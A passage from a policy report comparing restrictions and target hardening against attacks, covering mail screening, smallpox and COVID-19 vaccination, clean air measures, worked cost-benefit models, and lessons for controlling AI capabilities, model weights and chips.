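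Those sites caught the ricin letters to President Obama in 2013 and President Trump in 2020. Ricin did reach the Senate majority leader's mailroom in 2004, but nobody fell ill. Radiation that kills bacteria does not reliably destroy toxins such as ricin, and the anthrax detectors don't test for them.

Mail screening has the same advantage as an airport checkpoint, because nearly all letters pass through a limited number of machines. Any spores would also be far more concentrated above a sorting machine than on a city street. But screening protects only against attacks by post, and someone with a dangerous germ could release it another way.

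### The 2003 smallpox campaign

After the anthrax letters, the US government also bought enough smallpox vaccine for every American, including 155 million doses under a $428 million contract. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate some people before any attack. Health workers would go first, so they could safely treat patients and vaccinate everyone else.

The US civilian smallpox vaccination campaign began on 24 January 2003 and aimed to vaccinate 500,000 volunteers within 30 days, then as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers. After ten weeks it had reached about 6 percent of the first target, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination*. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) gives a total of 38,004 by late July, or 7.6 percent. The armed forces, which could order people to take part, had vaccinated about 450,000, according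 to Firehouse's *Smallpox Vaccination Program Fizzles* (2003).

Health workers had good reasons to refuse the vaccine. It contained a live virus that occasionally caused serious illness, and interest faded after reports of heart problems, according to Relias Media's *IOM*. Institute of Medicine records show that the government did not propose compensation for people injured by the vaccine until 6 March, almost six weeks after vaccinations began.

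The government also never explained how likely an attack was. Considering only their own risk of death, a nurse gains from vaccination before an attack if

a × r > v

where a is the chance of an attack, r is the extra risk of dying in one because the nurse waited, and v is the chance that the vaccine kills. Doctors in the 1960s saw about one death per million first vaccinations. If waiting raised the nurse's risk of death in an attack by one in a thousand, vaccination made sense only if the chance of an attack was above one in a thousand. No one outside government could tell whether it was.

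The low turnout did less harm than it might seem. Smallpox vaccine can prevent the disease or make it milder even if people receive it within about three days of exposure, so most of the benefit came from having doses and people trained to give them. The Institute of Medicine urged officials to aim for preparedness instead of a target number of vaccinations. Even so, the campaign shows that a plan can fail if it relies on people accepting a small risk now to avoid a danger they can't see.

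### What COVID-19 tested

Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine design two days later. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. The fastest any vaccine had been developed before was about four years, for mumps.

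Testing and manufacturing, not design, took up most of the 326 days. By the end of that period, official counts had reached about 1.5 million deaths, including more than 270,000 in the United States. The World Health Organization later estimated that 4.5 million more people died in 2020 than in a normal year.

Estimates of how many lives the COVID-19 vaccines saved vary widely. Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London calculated in 2022 that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, or 19.8 million including deaths that official counts missed. John Ioannidis and colleagues estimated only 2.5 million for 2020 to 2024, partly because they assumed the virus killed a smaller share of the people it infected. Both teams had to model what would have happened without vaccines. Even 2.5 million lives saved would be a great success for target hardening, though the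 vaccines came too late for the first wave.

The speed of COVID-19 vaccine development may be hard to repeat. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the SARS outbreak of 2003 and already knew which part of the virus to target. By contrast, four decades of work on HIV have not produced a vaccine. An attacker might also choose a germ that existing vaccines don't stop, or release it in several cities at once, which would leave less time to respond.

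In other ways an attack could be easier to handle than COVID-19. Anthrax isn't contagious, and doctors already have antibiotics for it. Would-be attackers have also been much less capable than planners feared. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026) notes that after September 2001 terrorists experimented only with crude weapons of low lethality. As a result, no large attack has tested the stockpile or BioWatch. Mauroni's *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) concludes that the country may be better prepared, but that it isn't clear by how much.

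### Protection that works against many germs

Masks, clean air and germicidal light work against airborne germs even when no one knows which one is spreading. They could therefore protect people during the months before a vaccine arrives, and an attacker can't easily get around them by choosing a different virus.

Mask trials have mostly tested whether asking people to wear ordinary masks helps. In a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages, free masks and encouragement raised proper mask-wearing from 13 to 42 percent of people and cut confirmed COVID-19 illness by about 9 percent. In Norway, 8.9 percent of people asked to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks reported a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2 percent of those asked not to. A 2023 Cochrane review that combined earlier trials found little or no effect. These trials are a poor guide to what good respirators could do for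 nurses or power-station staff in a deadly outbreak. An N95 respirator must filter out at least 95 percent of the particles that are hardest to catch. It only helps if it fits and people keep it on, but they would have more reason to wear it properly in such an outbreak.

Ventilation may protect people more because they don't have to do anything for it to work. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found that the risk of COVID-19 was at least 74 percent lower in classrooms with mechanical ventilation. But only about 300 classrooms had it, and their schools may have differed in other ways, so the true effect could be much smaller.

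Germicidal ultraviolet light has an older and more mixed record. During a measles epidemic in 1941, lamps near the ceilings of some Philadelphia classrooms seemed to work very well. Among susceptible pupils, 13 percent caught the disease, compared with 54 percent in schools without lamps. Later trials elsewhere found less benefit, possibly because the children also mixed on school buses. A newer kind, far-UVC, is thought to be safe enough to shine directly on people. In a room-sized test chamber, it removed 98 percent of airborne bacteria within five minutes. A recent Australian trial of ultraviolet devices in care homes found no significant difference by its main measure and about 12 percent fewer infections by another. Lamps in one place can prevent only some cases because people get infected in many places.

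Sequencing wastewater can give everyone an earlier warning, though it doesn't block infection. Researchers in San Diego found new COVID-19 variants in sewage up to 14 days before clinics did. But they knew which virus to look for. To find an unknown one, a laboratory has to read all the genetic material in a sample and pick out a few suspicious fragments from a huge number of harmless ones. ASPR's budget plan includes money for this kind of sequencing and for extending wastewater monitoring to more germs.

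None of these measures is ready on the scale a severe attack would require. The American stockpile handed out 85 million N95 respirators during the 2009 flu pandemic and never replaced most of them. When COVID-19 arrived, the stockpile held about 12 million, while officials thought a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion. The main American standard for keeping infectious particles out of indoor air dates from 2023 and is voluntary. Far-UVC lamps are on sale, but few buildings have them, and researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce.

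### Less money for vaccines

The United States has cut funding for the technology behind its fastest-developed vaccines. Moderna's and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which developers can aim at a new target by changing its genetic sequence. In May 2025 the health department cancelled awards worth up to $766 million for Moderna's pandemic flu vaccines. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections of the nose and throat. The COVID-19 vaccines did prevent severe illness better than infection, but preventing severe illness saves most of the lives.

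The government has funded a more traditional vaccine made from whole inactivated flu viruses. ASPR reports that the vaccine protected animals against a wide range of strains and was due to enter mid-stage human trials in early 2026. If it works in people, it could be ready before anyone knows which flu strain will cause the next pandemic, but it would not protect against viruses other than flu.

ASPR's plan compares actual and requested budgets with what the agencies think they need.

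| US$ million | 2025 budget | 2026 request | Estimated need in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced development and first purchases | 2,148 | 1,783 | 13,735 |
| National stockpile | 980 | 750 | 2,052 |
| NIH research | 2,852 | 3,497 | 3,546 |

*FY 2026 Appropriations Requests* (2025), by the Alliance for Biosecurity, an industry group, shows that BioShield accounted for $825 million of the 2025 development budget. ASPR estimates a total need of $66.9 billion over five years, and a shortfall of half that if budgets stay at the level requested for 2026. The agencies that would spend the money made these estimates without weighing other priorities, so they are an upper limit more than a target. But the request does cut development and the stockpile, and the rise at NIH is overstated. ASPR says the NIH figures are too high because NIH's infectious-disease institute has since moved away from biodefence.

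ASPR also warns that some finished products may disappear if the stockpile can't afford them, because they have no other buyers. The government would then lose both the products and the money it spent developing them.

### Can defence keep up?

Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who tested DNA suppliers, argued in 2022 that vaccines can't arrive quickly enough to stop a deliberately released pandemic. Defenders have to prepare for every germ when an attacker needs only one that works. A virus also copies itself while factories are still producing the first doses.

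The US government aims to deliver a pandemic flu vaccine within 12 weeks of declaring an emergency, about a quarter of the time COVID-19 vaccines took. If 100 people had the virus on the first day and the total doubled every five days, about 11 million people would have caught it after 12 weeks. If masks and cleaner air slowed the doubling time to ten days, the total would be about 34,000.

Esvelt therefore wants governments to invest in respirators, germicidal light and early detection. Measures like these can also multiply one another's effects. If each case would otherwise infect three people, and masks prevent 30 percent of infections, cleaner air 40 percent of the rest and staying home when ill 25 percent of what remains, then

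3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.945

and the outbreak shrinks without a vaccine.

The percentages are illustrative, and the real ones could be lower. Many infections happen at home, where few people wear masks or run air filters. The measures also do little against germs that spread through food, insects or touch. Esvelt's proposal is persuasive for airborne viruses, which are probably the most dangerous case, but it requires governments to equip hospitals, essential workers and crowded buildings before an attack.

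Most people will never need an anthrax vaccine, but air filters and germicidal lamps that worked against an engineered virus should also prevent some ordinary colds and flu. An employer or school might pay for them to reduce sick days. This makes it important to measure how much they reduce everyday infections, which trials in offices and schools could do without waiting for a pandemic.

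## Under what conditions did each approach work?

Restrictions lasted longest when attackers had no easy substitute for what they had lost. They also tended to work at physical or commercial chokepoints, and against people who could use a weapon but could not make one themselves. Hardening worked best when one fix protected many targets and whoever had to pay for it could afford it. Some important cases don't fit these conditions, and there are too few good measurements to be sure that any of the conditions holds.

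### The cases side by side

The first seven rows of the table cover restrictions and the other six cover hardening. "Defenders" are whoever enforces the restriction or protects the target. "Speed of repair" is how quickly they can close a gap attackers have found. Entries such as "low" are rough judgements.

| Case | Chokepoint | Substitutes | Cost to legitimate users | Defenders | Speed of repair | Harm from one success | How long the effect lasted |
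|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox stocks | Two laboratories | None until scientists could build such viruses from DNA | Very low | Two governments | Untested | Catastrophic | About 40 years, now weaker |
| Fertiliser rule, Northern Ireland | Farm suppliers | The permitted fertiliser, after extra work | Low | One government | Needs a new law | A major bombing | About 19 years |
| EU precursor rules | Shops, weaker online | Unrestricted products, knives, vehicles | Low | 28 states and many shops | Over a year | Dozens of deaths | Unknown |
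| US encryption limits | None outside the US | 805 foreign products | High | One government | Impossible once people had copies | Varies widely | Most of a decade |
| Booter seizures | Web addresses, payments | Other booters | Almost none | A few police forces | Months between operations | Usually small | Up to 10 weeks |
| Select agent rules | Registered laboratories | Natural sources, unlisted germs | Costlier research | One government and its laboratories | Under a year to a decade | Five deaths in 2001, possibly far more | Unknown |
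| DNA screening | DNA suppliers | Suppliers that don't screen | Low | Many competing companies | One software update helps many suppliers | Possibly catastrophic | Too early to tell |
| Airport screening | Checkpoints | Kidnapping, assassination | Delays, fewer passengers | Airlines and governments, able to pay | Years | Few deaths before 2001 | At least 15 years |
| London's cordon | Eight checkpoints | Other districts | Some congestion | One rich district | Slow, with ageing equipment | Hundreds of millions of pounds | Unknown |
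| Hospital patches | Software maker | Other flaws | Interrupted work | 236 NHS trusts, many with weak security | Often over a month | Thousands of cancelled appointments | Lasting, once installed |
| Safer code in Android | Google | Other flaws, deception | Almost none | One rich company | Fewer repairs needed | Varies widely | Still growing after six years |
| Chip cards in Britain | Card networks | Online fraud | Low | Banks, able to pay | Years | Usually small | At least five years |
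| COVID-19 vaccines | None | Other germs, in an attack | Low | Governments and companies | 326 days to the first vaccine | Millions of deaths | Measured to 2024 |

### Substitutes mattered more than skill

Restrictions lasted longest when the restricted item had the worst substitutes. Smallpox had no substitute, and guarding two laboratories was enough for about 40 years. The IRA had to do extra work to use the permitted fertiliser, which hindered it for about 19 years. Foreign companies sold strong encryption, and the American limits failed within about a decade. When a booter was shut down, its customers could visit another website, and attacks recovered within weeks. Four cases can't prove much, and the smallpox figure isn't directly comparable with the others because it measures how long the virus stayed out of reach rather than a fall in attacks.

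Attackers' skill does not explain these differences. The IRA had its own chemists, while many people who rented attacks from booters were teenagers. If restrictions always worked best against the unskilled, closing booters should have had a longer effect than the restrictions on the IRA.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a framework for deciding whether to publish research that people could misuse. It argues that publication helps attackers most when they are in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to have made it themselves.

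Restricting materials likewise makes little difference to someone who would have failed anyway, such as the people who mailed ricin to politicians, or to an expert who can make the restricted ingredient. It works on the people in between, so its value depends on how many of them there are.

Ready-made products let less skilled people carry out attacks. Some American shops sell kits that target shooters mix to make exploding targets, and a bomber used such kits in New York and New Jersey in 2016. The National Academies found in 2018 that no federal agency had explicit authority over the sale of these kits. Customers of booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, also need no skill. Police can therefore stop thousands of them by closing one website, but only until its skilled operator opens another.

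### Where chokepoints leaked

A chokepoint is useful only if the authorities can see what passes through it. When the National Academies committee asked American makers of ammonium nitrate about exploding-target kits, it learned that none sold to the kits' manufacturers. The kits were still on sale, and the committee could not find out where their ammonium nitrate came from.

The anthrax letters are a worse fit. If the FBI identified the right man, the attacker already had authorized access through his job, so restricting access could not stop him.

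Governments also have to update restrictions. More than fifty years after the fertiliser rule, ministers have decided to legislate again on explosives precursors in Northern Ireland, according to the Northern Ireland Office's *NIO Explosives Precursors Consultation Response November 2025* (2025). Updating restrictions is easier when lawful users have a good alternative, as farmers did but American software companies did not.

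### Fixes that reach people without their help

Airport screening, chip cards and safer code in Android have the clearest measured benefits of the hardening measures in the table. In each case, a few rich organisations made the change, and it protected millions of people who had to do little themselves.

A fix that suits many targets protects them only if someone also gets it to them. The WannaCry patch and the 2003 smallpox vaccine were both available, but each hospital had to install the patch and nurses had to volunteer for the vaccine.

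Shevlane and Dafoe separate the question of whether a fix exists from how hard it is to apply everywhere. A company can repair its website for every visitor at once, but locks have to be changed building by building. In 2003 the security researcher Matt Blaze showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opens every door. He saw no simple and completely effective remedy except to give up master keys, which meant replacing locks and losing a useful system.

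COVID-19 vaccines are the main exception. They saved millions of lives even though hundreds of millions of people had to turn up for an injection. People were probably more willing than the nurses were in 2003 because they could see the disease around them, so a fix that depends on individual effort may work during a disaster but fail before one.

Banks could afford chip cards, and one design protected every card, but thieves could still switch to online fraud. Hardening, like restriction, works better when attackers lack good alternatives.

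### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how these conditions interact. Suppose 100 people want to carry out an attack, 20 obtain the means, and half of those succeed. That makes 10 successful attacks.

A restriction stops 12 of the 20, but 3 of the 12 find a substitute. This leaves 11 attackers and 5.5 successes.

Now suppose that defenders harden 70 percent of targets instead, which cuts the chance of success there from 50 percent to 10 percent. If attackers choose targets at random, their average chance of success is

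0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22

and the 20 attackers succeed 4.4 times. But if they can tell which targets are unprotected and attack only those, they succeed 10 times, as before.

| Measure | Successes if attackers choose at random | Successes if they pick unprotected targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Restriction | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Hardening | 4.4 | 10 |
| Both | 2.42 | 5.5 |

Hardening does slightly better than restriction in the middle column, but it does worse once more than about a fifth of attackers seek out unprotected targets. Defenders could hide their protection so that attackers can't avoid it, but they would lose some deterrence, since hijackers seem to have responded only to security they could see.

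The benefits of the two measures also overlap. Restriction prevents 4.5 successes by itself but only about 2 if defenders have already hardened their targets, because some of the people it stops would have failed anyway. A government that adds up the separate benefits of its programmes will therefore overestimate their combined effect.

**The restriction erodes.** Suppose a similar group of attackers appears every year. The restriction keeps out 9 of them in the first year, and that number halves each year as knowledge of how to get around it spreads. Successful attacks rise from 5.5 in the first year to 7.75 in the second and almost 8.9 in the third. The restriction will never prevent more than 9 successes in total, however long it stays in force. Hardening that stays effective prevents more than that within two years if attackers choose their targets at random.

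The restriction can still be valuable if hardening takes time, which is the idea behind Toner's adaptation buffer. If defenders need two years to protect their targets, the restriction prevents 6.75 of the 20 successful attacks that would otherwise happen in that time. In the third year, with the hardening finished, it prevents only about half of one successful attack.

**One success is catastrophic.** If a single success would be a disaster, what matters is the chance of at least one:

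P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of attackers and p is each one's chance of success, assuming that they succeed or fail independently. With both measures and random choice, n is 11 and p is 0.22, so the chance of disaster is about 93 percent. The measures have prevented three-quarters of the successes and hardly improved the outcome. Even with only two attackers left, the chance would be 39 percent.

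People able to cause a catastrophe are much rarer than this. If attackers were a hundred times rarer, the same two measures would cut the chance of disaster from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. Imperfect measures are therefore worth having against an attack that few people can carry out, but once many people can, only near-perfect protection is enough. This is a strong reason to keep the number of capable people small.

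### Barriers that cost time

The example treats each attacker as either stopped or not, but most barriers cost attackers time, and some of them give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, model this for a hypothetical company whose AI system could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A simplified version of their model is

successes = N × Σ w(t) × s(t − d)

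Here N is the number of people who try, and w(t) is the share of them willing to spend t days on the attempt. s gives the chance of success after a given number of days of useful work, and d is the number of days they lose to the safeguards. Σ means adding up the results for every value of t.

A barrier that adds a week of work has little effect on someone prepared to work for a year, but it may stop someone who would give up after two weeks. This helps to explain how the fertiliser rule could stop the least able bomb makers but not the IRA.

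The company in the model estimates d by paying testers to get past its safeguards and recording how long they take. The other inputs are harder to measure. Clymer and colleagues rely partly on surveys of experts, who have seen very few real attempts at large-scale harm.

### Misuse prevented and use lost

A measure can prevent attacks and still do more harm than good. Anderljung and Hazell compare the harm it prevents with the legitimate use it destroys:

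harm prevented ÷ use lost = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio is the percentage of that harm a measure removes, divided by the percentage of legitimate value it removes. (One sentence in the paper inverts the targetedness ratio, but the equation is correct only with the definition given here.) If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the measure removes more harm than legitimate value.

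Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chemical is worth €1 billion a year to lawful users and that its misuse does €100 million of harm. The value ratio is 0.1. A licensing scheme that prevents 45 percent of the harm and 2 percent of the lawful use has a targetedness ratio of 22.5, and multiplying the two ratios gives 2.25. A complete ban might prevent 60 percent of the harm but 10 percent of the lawful use, which gives 0.6. The government should therefore choose the licensing scheme, even though the ban would prevent more harm.

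A measure's targetedness depends on how much more often it catches misuse than legitimate use, and on how much it reduces the harm of each misuse it catches compared with what it takes from each innocent user. The European precursor rules did well on the second comparison, because a hunter who had to buy weaker bleach lost very little. The encryption limits did badly on both, because nearly everyone needs encryption and serious criminals could get it elsewhere. Booters have so little legitimate value that police could close them indiscriminately and still do more good than harm.

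Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, think restrictions are most justified when misuse would do great harm, other measures are weak, and the restriction can be targeted. These are good tests of whether a restriction that worked would be worth its drawbacks, but they are less useful for judging whether it would work. In the historical cases, that depended heavily on whether substitutes were available. When police closed booters, the restriction clearly met every test except the size of the harm, yet its effect wore off within weeks.

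The ratio is also hardest to calculate where it matters most. A government can estimate what pool owners lose when they can't buy a chemical, but nobody knows how much harm a biological attack would do or how likely one is. Two analysts could reasonably arrive at value ratios for DNA synthesis that differ by a factor of a hundred. Anderljung and Hazell call for research to estimate the tradeoff for real measures. The ratio leaves out the cost of running the measure and counts a loss to a poor farmer the same as an equal loss to a large company.

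### When both sides spend more

New technology often helps attackers and defenders at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask who gains when both sides increase their efforts equally. One of their models concerns the search for software flaws. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D at random, the expected number that only the attacker knows is

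A × (N − D) ÷ N

With 100 flaws, the results are as follows.

| Flaws each side finds | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both search harder for software flaws, attackers benefit at first because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Defenders benefit later, as fewer flaws remain that they haven't found. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also find it in a model of ground invasion, where defenders leave gaps in their line until their army is large enough to cover the whole border.

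They give four conditions that together produce the pattern. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. Defenders must eventually be able to protect every point. Until they do, attackers must be able to find gaps. Finally, an attack must do real damage if it succeeds at even one point, and fail if it is stopped at every point.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that defenders can protect every point, because too many interceptors would get in one another's way. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of success, then on average 5 of 10 missiles get through, or 50 of 100. Larger arsenals on both sides then always favour the attacker.

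Hardening worked better at airports, where governments could screen almost everyone, than on city streets, where each new barrier still leaves attackers plenty of unprotected crowds.

The model of software flaws makes defence look easier than it is, because it assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that a flaw disappears as soon as a defender finds it. In practice, software companies keep adding code, and many organisations are slow to install patches. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders win in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. But automatic tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders sooner than the table shows.

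*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that technologies have no built-in balance because the result depends on strategy and politics. Garfinkel and Dafoe partly agree, since they define the balance for a particular goal, kind of conflict and set of opponents. The historical cases support their more cautious view. For example, the same bug-finding tool can favour the defender at Google and the attacker at a hospital.

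### When publication helps defenders

Publishing a weakness informs both attackers and defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that attackers gain little if they would have found the weakness anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain most if they did not already know about it, enough people then work on it, and those people can find a good remedy and spread it cheaply.

Software flaws usually do well on these tests. They are in steady supply, so attackers can find their own, and the maker can often fix a flaw completely within weeks. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore see a reasonable case for publishing a flaw after its maker has had time to prepare a patch. The case is weaker for flaws in equipment that is slow to get patches, such as hospital scanners.

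Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better shelter. Research on viruses falls in between. Publishing how a virus might become more dangerous could speed up work on a vaccine, but for some viruses, such as HIV, every attempt to make a vaccine has failed.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers who are deciding whether to publish to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. They reject the common defence of publication, that another team would soon publish the same result. Their advice is good for a journal or a funder, whose rules cover many teams, but less convincing for a single laboratory, which could withhold its paper and see a rival publish within months. Scientists therefore need a way to agree on secrecy where it is worthwhile.

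Researchers can publish a description of a result without releasing the tools that make it easy to use, or they can give defenders those tools first. Holding back the tools mainly hinders people who can use a finished tool but can't build one, since experts could rebuild it from the description.

### How far to trust these conditions

The best measurements come from the least harmful attacks, such as booter attacks and card fraud, because only these are common enough to count reliably. Conclusions about catastrophic attacks therefore rest partly on how card thieves and teenagers who use booters behave. These people may give up or switch to something else for different reasons than someone planning mass murder.

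Governments also tend to adopt several measures at once, as American airports did in early 1973, and to act just after a run of attacks. Attacks often fall after an unusually bad period anyway, so a new measure can get credit for a decline it didn't cause. The National Academies committee warned against making policy in a crisis because officials then respond too narrowly to the latest attack. Both problems would be smaller if governments prepared their measures in quiet years.

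Few of the cases had a comparison group. The British adverts against booters are an exception, because researchers could compare attacks on Britain with attacks on the United States. Without a comparison, a low death toll is hard to interpret. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* points out that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance between attack and defence. People may be safe because attacks are difficult, or because nobody currently wants to attack them.

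The cases are also famous, usually because an attack succeeded. Someone who gave up a plan after failing to buy a chemical probably left no police record. Relying on famous cases therefore makes both approaches look less effective than they were, and it may understate the effect of restrictions more, because guards can at least see a bomber who reaches a barrier.

These conditions come from the same cases that seem to confirm them, so new measures would be a fairer test. If substitutes matter as much as they appear to, the American DNA policy of November 2026 should do little to stop a determined buyer while some suppliers can skip screening, and much more if Congress extends it to all suppliers. If fixes work best when users don't have to act, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act should reduce successful attacks on new devices well before it helps hospitals that use old ones. American reports of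 suspicious DNA orders and European reports of exploited flaws should eventually provide some of the data to check both predictions.

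## Which of these lessons apply to AI?

Restricting an AI capability can delay determined attackers, but probably not for long, because the cost of matching any given level of performance falls by roughly three-quarters a year. Models that anyone can download resemble encryption software, which nobody could recall once it had spread, while models that a company runs on its own computers are more like DNA suppliers, which can turn customers away. Hardening targets doesn't depend on keeping AI scarce, but hardly anyone has tested how well it works against attackers who use AI.

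### Four positions

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, much as governments try to keep nuclear and chemical weapons from them. Sellers of advanced AI chips would need a licence naming each recipient, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed in their authorised locations. Companies would guard their models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds), build safeguards into the models they sell, and check their customers. Governments would agree to ban anyone from publishing the weights of a model as good at virology as an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect any of these controls to be perfect. They want security good enough to stop terrorists but not necessarily a superpower's spies, because keeping out the spies could take years and drive away foreign researchers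 whom American companies need.

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan put resilience first. They expect that a government trying to keep AI capabilities scarce would need ever stricter rules, such as licences for new models and limits on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They think a policy needs a stronger justification if it takes effect before any harm has occurred, burdens people who did nothing wrong, or bypasses normal lawmaking. But they don't reject every restriction. They regard export controls on chips as modest, and think that testing models before release could give defenders more time.

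Toner would use short delays to prepare, for example by teaching power and water companies about AI-driven attacks, building security tools with the newest models, and stockpiling protective equipment. Companies can lengthen the adaptation buffer, the time before a new capability becomes widely available, by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by predicting a dangerous capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner.

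Anderljung and Hazell, joined by Moritz von Knebel for the 2025 journal version of their paper, favour targeted restrictions where other measures fall short. In the 2023 version, they would prefer that an app built to undress people in photographs did not exist. But they would not simply block a language model from writing emails that could trick someone into revealing a password, because such emails look much like ordinary marketing. Instead, they suggest logging suspicious requests and investigating customers who make them repeatedly.

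The four positions are closer than they sound. Toner criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for wanting to stop the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but in the April 2025 version of their paper they call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution to malicious use" and say it gives policymakers time to build resilience. The main disagreement is over how much freedom and useful work to give up for a delay.

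### The frontier and a fixed level of capability

Toner distinguishes between restricting the frontier, meaning the best models at any moment, and restricting a fixed level of capability. The best models cost more to train each year, so a government that wants to control the frontier has to watch only a few rich companies. But a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and the cost of reaching that level keeps falling.

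GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, is an early example. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power to train it cost at least $4.6 million. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models, each using more computing power than GPT-3 took to train.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives two reasons for the fall in training costs. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power, and better methods get about three times as much performance from the same amount of computing power. Together, these divide the cost of training a model to a given level of performance by about 3.9 each year.

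Using a model gets cheaper at a similar rate. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks prices from February 2024 to October 2026 and finds that the price of a fixed capability falls by 71 percent a year, halving in under seven months. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model, but new models are more capable for the same price. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025.

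It is uncertain how quickly the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on graduate-level science questions with an open-weight model fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, excluding savings from cheaper hardware, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a much higher rate for developers catching up with a level that others have already reached. A commenter there considers a 16- to 26-fold fall each year reasonable for test scores, but too high as a measure of underlying progress. The cost of reaching dangerous skills could also fall more slowly than the cost of reaching a given test score, because developers can train a model to do well on a test.

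If a capability costs C today and becomes g times cheaper each year, an attacker who can spend A must wait

years = ln(C ÷ A) ÷ ln(g)

The table applies this to a capability that costs $100 million today and an attacker with $100,000. The lowest and highest rates roughly match the ends of the confidence interval for the science questions, after adding the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Times cheaper each year | Cost after two years | Years until the attacker can afford it |
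|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | 10 |
| 4 | $6.3 million | 5 |
| 9 | $1.2 million | 3.1 |

The formula also shows how long a restriction can delay attackers by raising their costs. At the middle rate, making computing power ten times as expensive for attackers delays them by about 20 months, while doubling its price delays them by only six. Attackers wait much less if a developer publishes a model with the same capability, because they then pay only to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a home graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

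Uranium has stayed a chokepoint because the amount needed for a bomb has not shrunk in this way. If it had, Toner writes, officials could at first have watched a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have had to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan add that nuclear controls, though very expensive, did not need rebuilding every few years.

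Toner treats both biological weapons and attacks on power grids as problems that require a fixed level of capability, but this description fits biology better. Smallpox doesn't become harder to make over time, whereas a power company can raise the skill needed to break in by repairing its systems. In computer security, defenders with the newest models may therefore stay ahead of attackers with older ones. Toner accepts that this could work in some cases.

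### Model weights and encryption software

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't get the copies back, just as nobody could recall PGP. Websites can delete dangerous models that people upload. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misusers, but a motivated attacker can find a copy elsewhere. Restricting who receives the weights can fail too. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request in 2023, and a week later the weights had leaked online.

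Encryption controls failed partly because foreign companies could write equally good software. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so few organisations can supply a substitute while it is new. A developer can therefore delay the spread of a capability by keeping its model's weights secret, whereas the US government could not delay the spread of encryption because the methods were already public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers.

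Keeping weights private also harms defenders less than weakening encryption did, because defenders can use a model without having their own copy. But people lose real benefits, since open-weight models let them keep sensitive data on their own computers, adapt a model to a language that large companies neglect, and look for flaws independently.

Developers could adopt a compromise like the fertiliser rule in Northern Ireland, which still let farmers buy a diluted product. They can remove dangerous material from a model's training data before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective at preventing harmful retraining as defences added after training. But it may also make the model worse at useful work, and an attacker who has the missing material could try to retrain the model on it, much as the IRA found a way to use the diluted fertiliser.

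### Chips and bomb ingredients

Chips are in some ways a better chokepoint than fertiliser. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and most AI computing power is in large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to report their location and stop working if someone moves them to a country where they aren't allowed.

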